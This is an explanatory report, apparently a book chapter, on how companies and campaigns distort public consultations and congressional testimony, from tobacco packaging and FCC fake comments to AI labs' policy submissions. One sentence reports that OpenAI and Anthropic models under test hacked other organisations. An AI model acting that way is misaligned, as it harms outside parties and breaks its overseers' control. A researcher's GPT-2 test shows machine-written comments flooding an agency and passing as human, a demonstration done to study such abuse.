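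In July 2013 the government announced that it would wait for evidence from Australia, and four months later it ordered another review. Doubts about the evidence were among the main reasons it gave for waiting. The companies had worked hard to create such doubts, but ministers may also have had doubts of their own, so no one can say how much difference the companies' efforts made.

### Forecasts of cost and harm

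The tobacco companies also predicted that standardised packs would hurt the economy and increase smuggling. For *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) obtained 74 pieces of evidence that the companies had cited for these forecasts. They judged the quality poor and found no independent, peer-reviewed support for them. That is a reason to give the forecasts little weight, though a badly supported forecast can still come true.

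Campaigners make bold forecasts too. In Cancer Research UK's press release, Anna Gilmore, an author of all three UK studies, said that the government's delay up to March 2014 would mean another 148,554 children starting to smoke. The release does not explain how she reached such an exact number, or how many of those children would have started anyway.

Companies facing a new rule most often forecast what it will cost them to comply. Comparing the forecast with the actual cost once the rule is in force can reveal an error, but an error in either direction can be innocent. The total depends on the cost per unit and the number of units. Suppose a heater maker expects a new safety valve to cost $20 a heater and plans to sell a million heaters, so it forecasts $20 million. Even if the maker is right about the valve, the total will fall to $10 million if the ministry later exempts half the models,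 or rise to $40 million if sales double. A company can also forecast too low a cost by forgetting to include retraining for its fitters, or too high a cost by assuming it will have to use today's technology.

Honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates, so exaggeration may show up as a lean towards overestimates across many rules. But firms' estimates can be checked against outcomes only for rules that governments adopt, and this can hide the lean completely.

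Companies can exaggerate the cost of every proposed rule and still have a perfect forecasting record on the rules the government adopts. In a hypothetical case, ten rules would each cost $30 million, but honest companies mistakenly forecast $20 million for five of them and $40 million for the other five. The government adopts any rule with a forecast below $35 million, so it adopts the first five. All five then cost more than forecast, and the honest companies appear to have played down the costs. If the companies instead add $10 million to every forecast, the forecasts become $30 million and $50 million. The government adopts the same five rules, and their forecasts turn out to be exactly right.

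A company's own planning figures from the time of the consultation would be a fairer test, because they do not depend on which rules the government later adopted.

### Citations in comments on US AI policy

Tobacco companies sent the UK government far more material than it could easily check. Some scholars expect AI companies to do the same to US agencies. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this danger "information capture", where well-resourced participants gain an advantage in rulemaking through the volume of technical information they submit.

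Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets on AI. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. These dockets came from ten agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments in total, and each had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Tran and colleagues removed comments shorter than two pages, copied campaign letters and some unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments annotated by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that it found every citation and invented none.

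A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from trade associations cited nearly seven, those from government bodies and civil society groups about nine, and those from universities almost ten. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited them about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

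These numbers give little support to the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm agencies with technical literature. Tran and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but only about comments, since companies also reach policymakers through lobbying, testimony and the media. Three features of the data limit the conclusion further.

The business category covers every kind of company that commented, so the results do not describe AI labs in particular. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government sources more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write about their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, counting the companies alone would understate what their industry submits.

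Tran and colleagues analysed only the first attachment to each comment and left out supplementary reports. Their method would therefore also miss most of the material in a case like tobacco, where more than three-quarters of what the companies sent was supplementary. This probably matters less in the AI dockets, where only 165 submissions had more than one attachment and the extra files were mostly copies in another format or items such as news articles and research papers.

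Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups do, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found this among food companies. About half of business comments contained a self-citation, but the rate did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Only 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of all self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

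In Tran and colleagues' data, 40% of the research works that businesses cited came from universities and 16% were the businesses' own. These figures do not support the statement in their discussion that business commenters refer to their own research most often. Businesses stood out only in the kind of their own research they cited. Of those 117 works, 75 were preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. However, preprints are normal in AI and made up 42% of all research citations in the comments. The data may also miss some self-citation by companies, because authorship is harder to trace for a web page than for a journal article.

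Citation counts do not measure honesty. BAT's heavily referenced submission would score better than a short, accurate letter that cited nothing. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources, so nobody knows whether comments on AI misquote research as often as BAT did. Finding out would require the same slow, page-by-page comparison.

### What AI labs told the White House

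Most of the leading US AI labs answered the White House's request for ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan. NITRD removed duplicates and tried to remove proprietary information, leaving 10,068 responses online, so the public would probably not see a trade secret even if a company had submitted one.

For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of the responses, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and used a language model to classify the full set. They found that the technology industry mostly wanted light regulation. The leading AI labs and internet platforms tended to favour speed and deregulation, while older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Few companies argued for safety measures, though Anthropic did.

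These findings concern commenters' preferences. Carvão and colleagues had the model record who wrote each comment and which of six outlooks on AI it fitted, such as "Safety Advocate" or "National Security Hawk". They did not set out to check whether the comments were accurate.

OpenAI's submissions mix facts, forecasts and requests. Christopher Lehane (2025), then the company's vice-president for global affairs, signed its answer to the Action Plan request in March and an October 2025 letter answering a later White House request about regulations that hinder AI. The table sorts some statements from both documents.

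| Statement by OpenAI | Date | Kind | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states have seen 781 AI bills so far this year | March | Fact | Yes; OpenAI links to a news report |
| More than 400 million people use ChatGPT | March | Fact | Not directly; OpenAI holds the data |
| Federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months | March | Fact | Yes, from government records |
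| OpenAI trains its models not to replicate works for the public | March | Fact | Partly, by testing what the models produce |
| If Chinese developers have free access to data and US companies lose fair use, the AI race is "effectively over" | March | Forecast | No; it has no date or measure |
| The first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years | October | Forecast | Hardly; the method is missing |
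| OpenAI will help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030 | October | Forecast | In 2030, if OpenAI defines "improve" |
| Companies that join a voluntary federal scheme should get relief from state laws on the security of advanced models | March | Request | Nothing to check |
| The US should build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year | October | Request | Nothing to check |

Both documents consist mostly of requests, since the National Science Foundation had asked for policy proposals. They include facts to support those requests, many of them about other parties, including China, the Chinese lab DeepSeek, state legislatures and slow federal offices. Even the admissions help the argument. Lehane conceded in March that America's lead in AI "is not wide and is narrowing", which would be awkward in marketing but strengthens the case for government support.

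Readers can check some of the factual claims with simple arithmetic. Lehane wrote in March that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example was the price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, which he said fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At a tenfold fall per year, the price would have dropped only 20- to 30-fold in that time. Either the example is far from typical or one of the figures is wrong, and old price lists would help settle which.

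The October letter contains a different kind of mistake. Lehane wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, more than half of all global growth, and that the US "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12% is relative to China's 429 GW, but a reader would naturally take it as the US share of global growth, which must be smaller. The mistake makes the US look stronger, which weakens OpenAI's case for building more power plants, so it was probably careless rather than deliberate.

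OpenAI gave outsiders three kinds of new information: its user numbers (which doubled to more than 800 million a week between the two documents), some details of planned data centres, and the results of two of its own studies. One study is the "internal analysis" behind the GDP forecast. The other, which OpenAI commissioned, estimates that its building plans will need about 20% of the country's existing workers in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Lehane did not link to the internal analysis or explain its method, so a reader cannot tell, for example, how much of the promised growth is simply spending on data centres, which itself counts towards GDP.

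Neither document includes a safety-test result for OpenAI's own models or an account of anything that went wrong with them. In March, Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" give instructions for illicit activities such as identity fraud, and linked to an assessment by the network company Cisco. He gave no matching figure for OpenAI's models, so an official reading the passage can't tell how well they perform.

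Not all these gaps should be treated as evasion. In the spring, the National Science Foundation required every respondent to include a sentence stating that its submission contained no confidential information, so that sentence is not evidence that OpenAI held back everything of interest. OpenAI reused it almost word for word in its October letter, when nobody required it. That letter replied to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told respondents to leave out confidential material. Neither document shows what companies tell officials in private.

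But the same notice asked respondents to attach or link to any data that were not widely published, and OpenAI's internal analysis seems to qualify. If the analysis was confidential, OpenAI could have left out its headline result too. By publishing only the result, it benefited from a striking number without exposing the analysis behind it to criticism.

The October notice also listed six numbered questions, including which AI activities federal rules were holding back and which rules were responsible, with legal citations. Lehane arranged his reply under four headings of his own and spent much of it on tax credits, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and training for electricians. The most informative passage was on safety testing, where he asked for clearer permission under export rules to test models for dangerous knowledge about weapons, and for legal immunity when companies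 test whether their models can produce child abuse material. Only a company that does such tests is likely to know where the law obstructs them. But he did not describe a single test that OpenAI had delayed or abandoned, though the question about activities now "inhibited, delayed, or otherwise constrained" seemed to call for such examples.

The notice's questions covered only rules that hinder AI, so a lab could answer them in full without disclosing anything about the risks of its own products, as it could with NIST's questions on agents.

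### What agencies do with the comments

Whether a slanted submission does harm depends on how agencies use it. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Research on actual influence is divided. Tran and colleagues describe early studies that found little sign of a business advantage, later ones that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules, and recent computer analyses that found at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what they get.

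Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 may explain part of the disagreement. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text of the rule. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

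If Love is right, being quoted in a final rule is poor evidence that a company got its way, and agencies may also check facts less carefully. An agency that mainly needs to show a court that it considered an argument can answer it without checking whether its figures are true. Unchecked figures do little damage when the agency rejects the comment, but about a third of the citations came with a change to the rule. Love's measure also leaves out rules that agencies delay or never issue. It could not have captured the UK government's 2013 decision to put standardised packaging on hold, because a postponed rule has no final text to compare.

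## Fake, mass and sponsored comments

A company can distort a consultation without signing anything false. It can pay contractors to find supporters without looking closely at how they do it, or fund groups that then comment as if they were independent. Comment flooding means sending large numbers of comments, whether real, copied or fake, to drown out others or suggest wide support. The best-documented case was in 2017 at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

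### The net neutrality campaign

Net neutrality rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015 and proposed to repeal them in 2017. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. That is more than the 19.77 million that Marcum and Paine (2026) counted in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* across all 62,432 rulemaking dockets in their data from the main federal comment site, which the FCC does not use.

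Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that Letitia James, New York's attorney general, had found nearly 18 million of the FCC comments to be fake. The fakes came from both sides. According to James's report, as quoted by HuffPost, the industry campaign used real people's names without their consent, while the fake comments on the other side used names invented by software.

| Who sent the fakes | Position | Number | Names |
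|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors for the broadband industry | Repeal the rules | More than 8.5 million | Real people |
| One 19-year-old student | Keep the rules | More than 7.7 million | Invented |
| Unknown | Keep the rules | More than 1.6 million | Invented |

The industry funded the campaign through Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T, Comcast and large trade associations. The group spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. Law & Crime quotes the report as saying the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that he wanted Pai to be able to talk about the large number of supportive comments. The campaign was therefore paying for a number Pai could quote, and the comments did not need to contain new facts.

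Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that Broadband for America hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to invite consumers who signed up for a gift card or a discounted children's film to join the campaign against net neutrality. If a consumer agreed, the lead generator was to record the person's name, address and consent, and the campaign would file a comment in that name.

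Nearly every lead generator failed to ask people for their consent. Some took names and addresses they already held and reported that these people had agreed. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that LCX, a small advertising company in California, delivered more than 1.5 million supposed supporters. It had copied about 1.4 million of them from hacked records posted online in 2016. Most of the other 100,000 were names it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

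People first found forged comments under their own names or those of dead relatives. In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao grouped the comments by similarity and found 1.3 million that were versions of one template with certain words swapped. This showed that a computer had produced the text, but not who had sent it. Reporters asked the FCC for its server logs, and it refused. But it had let campaigns upload comments in bulk, and it did release records of who had uploaded what.

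BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* used those records to trace Kao's comments to a batch of 1.9 million from Media Bridge, a political consultancy that had hired LCX. The reporters checked large samples of the email addresses against known data breaches, and 94% appeared in a single breach. No other large uploader had an overlap above 50%. The batch included a comment from a "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, with the same street address as in the stolen file. Media Bridge denies fraud and replied that a high match rate is a sign of real people, since most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. That could explain matches scattered over many breaches, but it hardly explains so many in one.

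James's office could go further than the reporters because it could issue subpoenas and read internal documents. But its report appeared in May 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal. The FCC held that vote even though, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*, 18 state attorneys general had asked the day before for a delay so that investigators could look into the comments.

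### What the broadband companies knew

James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. It still criticised them, and NextTV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the organisers ignored several significant warning signs that the comments might not be authentic and concealed the industry's part in the campaign.

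The way the companies organised the work makes their ignorance plausible, though the finding does not prove it. Broadband for America hired the consultancy Century Strategies, which hired Media Bridge, which hired LCX. Century Strategies told BuzzFeed News that its vendors had assured it that they checked all names and addresses against public databases. Stolen identities would easily pass that check because they belong to real people. Only contacting a sample of those people would have revealed that they had never agreed, and nobody in the chain had much reason to pay for a check that might invalidate comments.

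The lead generators paid about $5 million in two rounds of settlements, some of it for other campaigns. In the second round, Lead ID paid $30,000 after fabricating 1.5 million responses on net neutrality (Insurance Journal, 2023), which is two cents per response. The broadband companies, which gained most from the repeal, paid nothing in the settlements. For such a company, hiring contractors lowers both the chance of being caught and the loss if the fraud comes out.

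Several of the contractors had worked on other campaigns. LCX fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal office that oversees offshore energy in 2017 and 2018.

### Copied, forged and machine-written comments

Campaign groups of all kinds ask supporters to send a ready-made letter. A copied comment is honest if the sender agreed to it, but the agency learns nothing new from the thousandth copy except that another person cared enough to send it. Software can easily find identical or nearly identical text, and the EPA often posts one letter to stand for thousands. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that a recent water rule received 121,798 comments, of which 2,095 were posted. Mass campaigns probably explain the gap.

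A comment under a stolen name is harder to catch because the text may look normal. The agency has to ask the named person whether they wrote it, or look for patterns across many names, as the reporters did with the data breach. Asking is slow, and most people do not reply.

Machine-written comments are meant to evade searches for duplicates. The 2017 campaigns used a crude method in which a program builds a sentence from several parts, picking each part from a list of near-synonyms. With eight parts and three options for each, it can produce 3⁸ = 6,561 versions of one sentence, and two such sentences give about 43 million combinations. No two comments need to match exactly, but they share a sentence structure that text analysis can find, as Kao's did.

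Comments written by language models do not share a common template. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test that Weiss ran in October 2019, when Idaho was seeking federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. He further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments from earlier consultations, and wrote a program to submit its output through the official website. Over four days the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 that the proposal received. He then told the agency and withdrew them.

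Weiss also asked 108 online workers to sort comments into human-written and machine-written. After practising on more obvious examples, they classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Officials who read comments for a living might do better, but they would now face far stronger models than the 2019 one Weiss used.

He recommended CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. These make it harder for one program to submit thousands of comments, but they do not reveal who wrote the text or whether the person named agreed to it. Machine-written text is also not in itself a sign of fraud. In Britain, a service called Objector drafts planning objections for residents who oppose nearby developments. A planning office may dislike the extra work, but the objectors are real and mean what they send. An agency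 that screened out every machine-written comment would reject these objections and still let through forged letters typed by a person.

### Campaigns using AI platforms in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually gets fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item. This time more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules came in through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

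A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found some evidence of forgery. The authority's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were forged, and the authority drew no firm conclusion. The headline also overstates the evidence, because nobody outside the campaign knows how it used AI. CiviClick's software can write a different letter for each sender, but the company did not answer the newspaper's questions.

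Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had helped residents learn about the costs of the rules and speak up easily. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 real replies would be a response rate of about 4%, which is not absurd. Klink did not say who had paid for the campaign. His other firm, California Strategies, has more than 100 clients, including the parent company of the region's gas supplier, but that does not show the gas company funded the emails.

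Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) reports that San Francisco Bay Area residents told the *San Francisco Chronicle* they had never sent comments on air rules that appeared under their names. CleanTechnica (2026) reports allegations against CiviClick over gas infrastructure in North Carolina, and SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several US communities receiving seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Most of these cases concern local bodies, which have fewer staff than a federal agency to check who wrote to them.

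### New defences

California responded with SB 1159, which became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Under the law, an AI system is not a "person" with a right to comment or request public records. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud. They had a point about fraud, since forged comments are submitted under human names and the new definition does not help officials recognise them. In June, the Assembly committee proposed an amendment aimed more directly at forgery, which would make it unlawful to falsely claim that a real person had taken part.

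The version before the committee also let agencies use the detection tools that California requires large AI developers to provide. According to the committee, those tools have to recognise images, audio and video, so they may help against a fake witness on a video call but do little about 20,000 emails.

In a smaller repair, the General Services Administration removed a question from the form on the main federal comment site, which it runs, in September 2026. The question asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and the site added any number up to 999,999 to the public tally. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on one docket, the count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Totals from before the change remain on the site. A maintenance order for a single aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad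 cannot prove that someone inflated that figure, and most of the counts in their random sample of 300 proposed rules looked normal.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, is studying how agencies process comments, including how they use AI to do so. The conference's members could take up the resulting recommendations in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

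### Sponsored voices

A firm can also influence a consultation by paying real organisations that comment under their own names. The broadband campaign's plan included coordinated filings from free-market economists and the industry. An official reading such a filing cannot tell that it is part of an industry plan unless its author says so.

A group's name can also hide its backers. In 2018 South Carolina lawmakers received a large number of emails supporting the sale of a local energy company to Dominion Energy. The Consumer Energy Alliance, whose members include Dominion, ExxonMobil and Chevron, had organised them. When the state's House majority leader phoned a friend whose name was on one of the emails, the friend said someone was impersonating him. The alliance asked for an official investigation, found discrepancies in its contractors' data and said it had stopped collecting comments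 this way until better safeguards existed.

The effect of donations to charities is harder to establish. Suppose the heater maker from the earlier examples gives money to a charity for older people, and a year later the charity tells the ministry that more expensive heaters would leave pensioners cold. The money may have changed what the charity said, or the company may have picked a charity that already agreed with it. Comparing funded charities with unfunded ones cannot show which happened, because the funded ones would side with the company in either case.

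Following the same charity over time is more informative. If the charity starts commenting on heater rules soon after the grant and stops when the grant ends, the money probably influenced it. Even then, the company may have timed its gift for when it expected the charity to comment. The best test would use grants that rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as a drop in the company's profits.

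A company can give officials a false picture of opinion by funding groups that already agree with it. Suppose ten charities have views on a ministry's heater rules, five on each side, and none can afford staff to write a response. If the company pays for a policy officer at each of the five that agree with it, the ministry will receive five sincere comments, all on the same side. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but the ministry will think that charities are united. Requiring respondents to name any funder with a stake in the outcome would reveal the connection, though not whether the money had changed anyone's view.

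### Whether flooding changes rules

US law does not require federal agencies to weigh the number of comments, and officials say they look at substance. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research finding that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules, but they also cite work by Yackee and colleagues finding that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content. Both findings may be right if agencies give more weight to ten separately argued comments than to ten thousand copies of one.

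The two FCC votes fit the view that the number of comments matters little. In 2014 a conservative nonprofit, American Commitment, gathered nearly 800,000 submissions against net neutrality and claimed a "landslide", but the commission adopted the net neutrality rules. In 2017 Kao estimated that 99.7% of the comments that were neither duplicates nor prewritten favoured keeping the rules, but the commission repealed them. Both votes were 3–2 along party lines. People who write their own comments are not a fair sample of the public, but the commissioners apparently were not guided by either those comments or the copied letters.

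In the Los Angeles vote, by contrast, people inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Flooding may work better on a local board that rarely hears from the public than on a federal agency used to large campaigns, though one close vote is weak evidence for that.

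Studies that compare comments with final rules would also miss the effect the broadband industry said it wanted. If Pai had already decided on repeal, millions of supportive comments could make the decision easier to defend without changing the rule. Large comment counts can also mislead the public. News reports in 2026 said a proposal to change how the US government awards grants had drawn 500,000 comments, when the site had posted about 164,000.

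Flooding officials with comments uses up staff time even when it fails to change a rule. Marcum and Paine found that comments on the main federal site rose from an average of about 279,000 a year in 2008 to 2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016 to 2025, mainly because a few dockets attracted very large campaigns. If an official spent one minute on each of the 20,000 Los Angeles emails, reading them would take more than eight working weeks. Software can cut that time sharply when the letters are copies, but much less when each one is worded differently, and the few comments with useful facts become harder to find.

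The damage to trust may last longer. The South Carolina majority leader told BuzzFeed News that the fake emails had "poisoned the well", because he now wonders whether each new message comes from someone who really needs help. Officials who react this way will discount some real messages. That hurts ordinary people more than large companies, whose lobbyists can ask for a meeting.

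## What company leaders tell legislatures

A company can have its lawyers, a trade association or a contractor answer a written consultation, but a congressional committee can ask for the chief executive by name and put that person under oath. How much the committee learns still depends on who controls the questions and how carefully the witness words the answers.

### Who can ask, and who can insist

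The committee's chair decides whom to invite. If a witness refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, an order to appear or hand over documents. According to the Congressional Research Service, almost all House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, while most Senate committees require the consent of the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority party members. If a witness ignores the subpoena, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the witness must comply.

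The minority party can usually call some witnesses of its own at a hearing, but it cannot schedule the hearing or compel anyone to attend. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had hacked other organisations, House Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify in public, so they had to write to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking him to arrange it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, notes that Johnson had met one of the proposed witnesses, OpenAI's Sam Altman, in June and called the meeting very productive. The Democrats also wrote to both companies.

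In a public House hearing, each committee member gets up to five minutes with each witness. Forty members would have 200 minutes in total, split into forty separate turns, and many members use part of their turn to make a speech. Members can also send written questions afterwards, and the committee usually publishes the answers with the hearing record.

Closed-door questioning allows more follow-up. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that committee lawyers in House depositions can question a witness in rounds of up to 60 minutes a side. A lawyer with an hour has as much time as twelve members get at a public hearing and can spend all of it on one subject.

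### What the law punishes

Three federal laws matter most to a witness who misleads Congress.

| Law | Does it require an oath? | What must prosecutors prove? |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | No | The witness knew that a statement on a relevant point was false |
| Perjury | Yes | The witness deliberately gave false testimony on a relevant point |
| Obstruction of Congress | No | The witness acted with an improper purpose, for example by misleading a committee or withholding documents from it |

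The oath matters less than it seems, because the false-statements law applies at congressional hearings whether or not the witness has sworn to tell the truth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018).

Proving what the witness knew is much harder. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Supreme Court ruling that false testimony given through "confusion, mistake, or faulty memory" is not perjury. A chief executive who says "I don't recall" is therefore safe from a perjury conviction unless prosecutors can show that he did remember.

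A literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again, it reasoned.

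The obstruction law is broader because it can cover misleading statements and withheld documents. But prosecutors still have to prove an improper purpose, and Congress can only refer the case to the Justice Department, which rarely prosecutes.

### Tobacco executives on nicotine

In April 1994 the heads of seven US tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each in turn whether nicotine was addictive. All seven said it was not, most in nearly the same words: "I believe that nicotine is not addictive."

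Within weeks, newspapers reported on leaked papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo, its general counsel had written that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Later lawsuits made public millions of pages of documents from across the industry, including extensive research on how nicotine affects smokers.

The executives' defence rested on the meaning of "addictive". The head of R.J. Reynolds told the subcommittee that cigarettes did not meet the classic definition because they do not intoxicate. The US Surgeon General had avoided the word in 1964 but used it in 1988, six years before the hearing. Saying "I believe" also protected the executives, because to prove perjury prosecutors would have needed to show what each man privately thought, which they could not do with a lawyer's memo from 31 years earlier.

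The Justice Department investigated for several years and charged none of the seven. In 1999 it sued the companies under civil racketeering law, which required a lower standard of proof and let it use decades of company statements. The company documents had been too weak to convict a witness, but in 2006 a federal judge relied on them in ruling that the main companies had committed fraud, in part by publicly denying that nicotine was addictive when they knew it was.

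### Amazon on its sellers' data

Amazon runs a marketplace for other sellers and also sells its own brands there. In July 2019 a House antitrust subcommittee asked whether the company used data about those sellers to design competing products. Nate Sutton, an Amazon lawyer, testified that "we don't use individual seller data directly to compete".

In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing internal documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees, that Amazon staff had used sellers' data to develop competing products. In one case they had studied detailed sales figures for a car-boot organiser before Amazon launched its own. One seller accounted for almost all of those sales, but Amazon treated figures as "aggregated" if they covered more than one seller. Under that definition, Sutton's answer could be true even if staff used data that a small business would regard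 as its own.

Amazon said its policy banned the use of non-public data on individual sellers, and it opened an internal investigation. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told the subcommittee in July 2020 that he could not guarantee that nobody had ever broken the policy. His answer was more candid than Sutton's because he distinguished the company's policy from what its staff had done, but he gave it only after the newspaper had published its evidence.

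In March 2022, members of the House Judiciary Committee from both parties referred Amazon and some of its executives to the Justice Department for possible obstruction. They said the company had refused to hand over records that could have settled the matter, including those of its internal investigation. Amazon said the accusation had no factual basis. No charges have become public. Sutton may have been sincerely describing Amazon's written policy. In that case, his answer was wrong about the company's practice but was not a crime.

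### Oil companies on climate change

In October 2021 the House Oversight Committee asked the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP America and Shell Oil whether their companies had misled the public on climate change. Darren Woods of ExxonMobil testified that his company's public statements on the subject had always been truthful and in line with mainstream science at the time. He also said the company supported the Paris climate agreement.

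The committee then subpoenaed internal documents, mostly from 2015 onwards. They showed, for example, that in 2019 ExxonMobil had asked an industry group to remove a reference to the Paris agreement from a policy statement, because it might commit members to campaign for the agreement's goals. This makes the company's support look weak, but it does not make Woods's statement false, because a firm can support an agreement without promising to lobby for it.

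The evidence against his historical claim is stronger, but the committee did not uncover it. Journalists and academics had already found papers from the late 1970s and 1980s in which Exxon scientists forecast global warming with considerable accuracy. In the 1990s the company's leaders publicly stressed how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil responds that its critics quote selectively and that its position changed as the science developed.

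Republicans won control of the House in the 2022 elections, and the committee's Democrats lost the power to demand more documents. In 2024 senior Democrats in both chambers published a joint report and asked the Justice Department to investigate the companies. No charges have become public.

In all three cases, the qualifications ("I believe", "individual", "directly", "at the time") made the testimony harder to prove false. A committee that hears a qualification like these can ask what it excludes. Sutton could have told the subcommittee whether Amazon's staff ever looked at a report in which one seller made nearly all the sales, but only a member who knew how Amazon defined its terms would have thought to ask.

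### Sam Altman on licences and equity

In his first testimony to Congress, in May 2023, Altman made two statements that critics have since held against him. He recommended that a new government agency license the most capable AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money, Altman also said he had no equity in OpenAI.

Altman has changed his position on licensing. By May 2025 he was warning a Senate committee against ill-considered regulation that would slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes that hearing as a notable shift for him and some other industry leaders. In June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject a requirement that the government approve models before release, and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

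None of this shows that he lied in 2023, because a recommendation is an opinion and people can change their opinions. The recommendation would have been insincere only if OpenAI was privately planning to oppose licensing at the time. The reversal suggests that lawmakers should give little weight to a company's support for a rule that nobody has drafted yet, because the company can withdraw that support when a bill appears.

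The statement about equity is a matter of fact, so outsiders can check it. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued Altman and the company, and Altman testified in the case in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice, Musk's lawyer challenged him for telling the Senate that he had no equity without disclosing an indirect interest. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman confirmed holding such an interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran.

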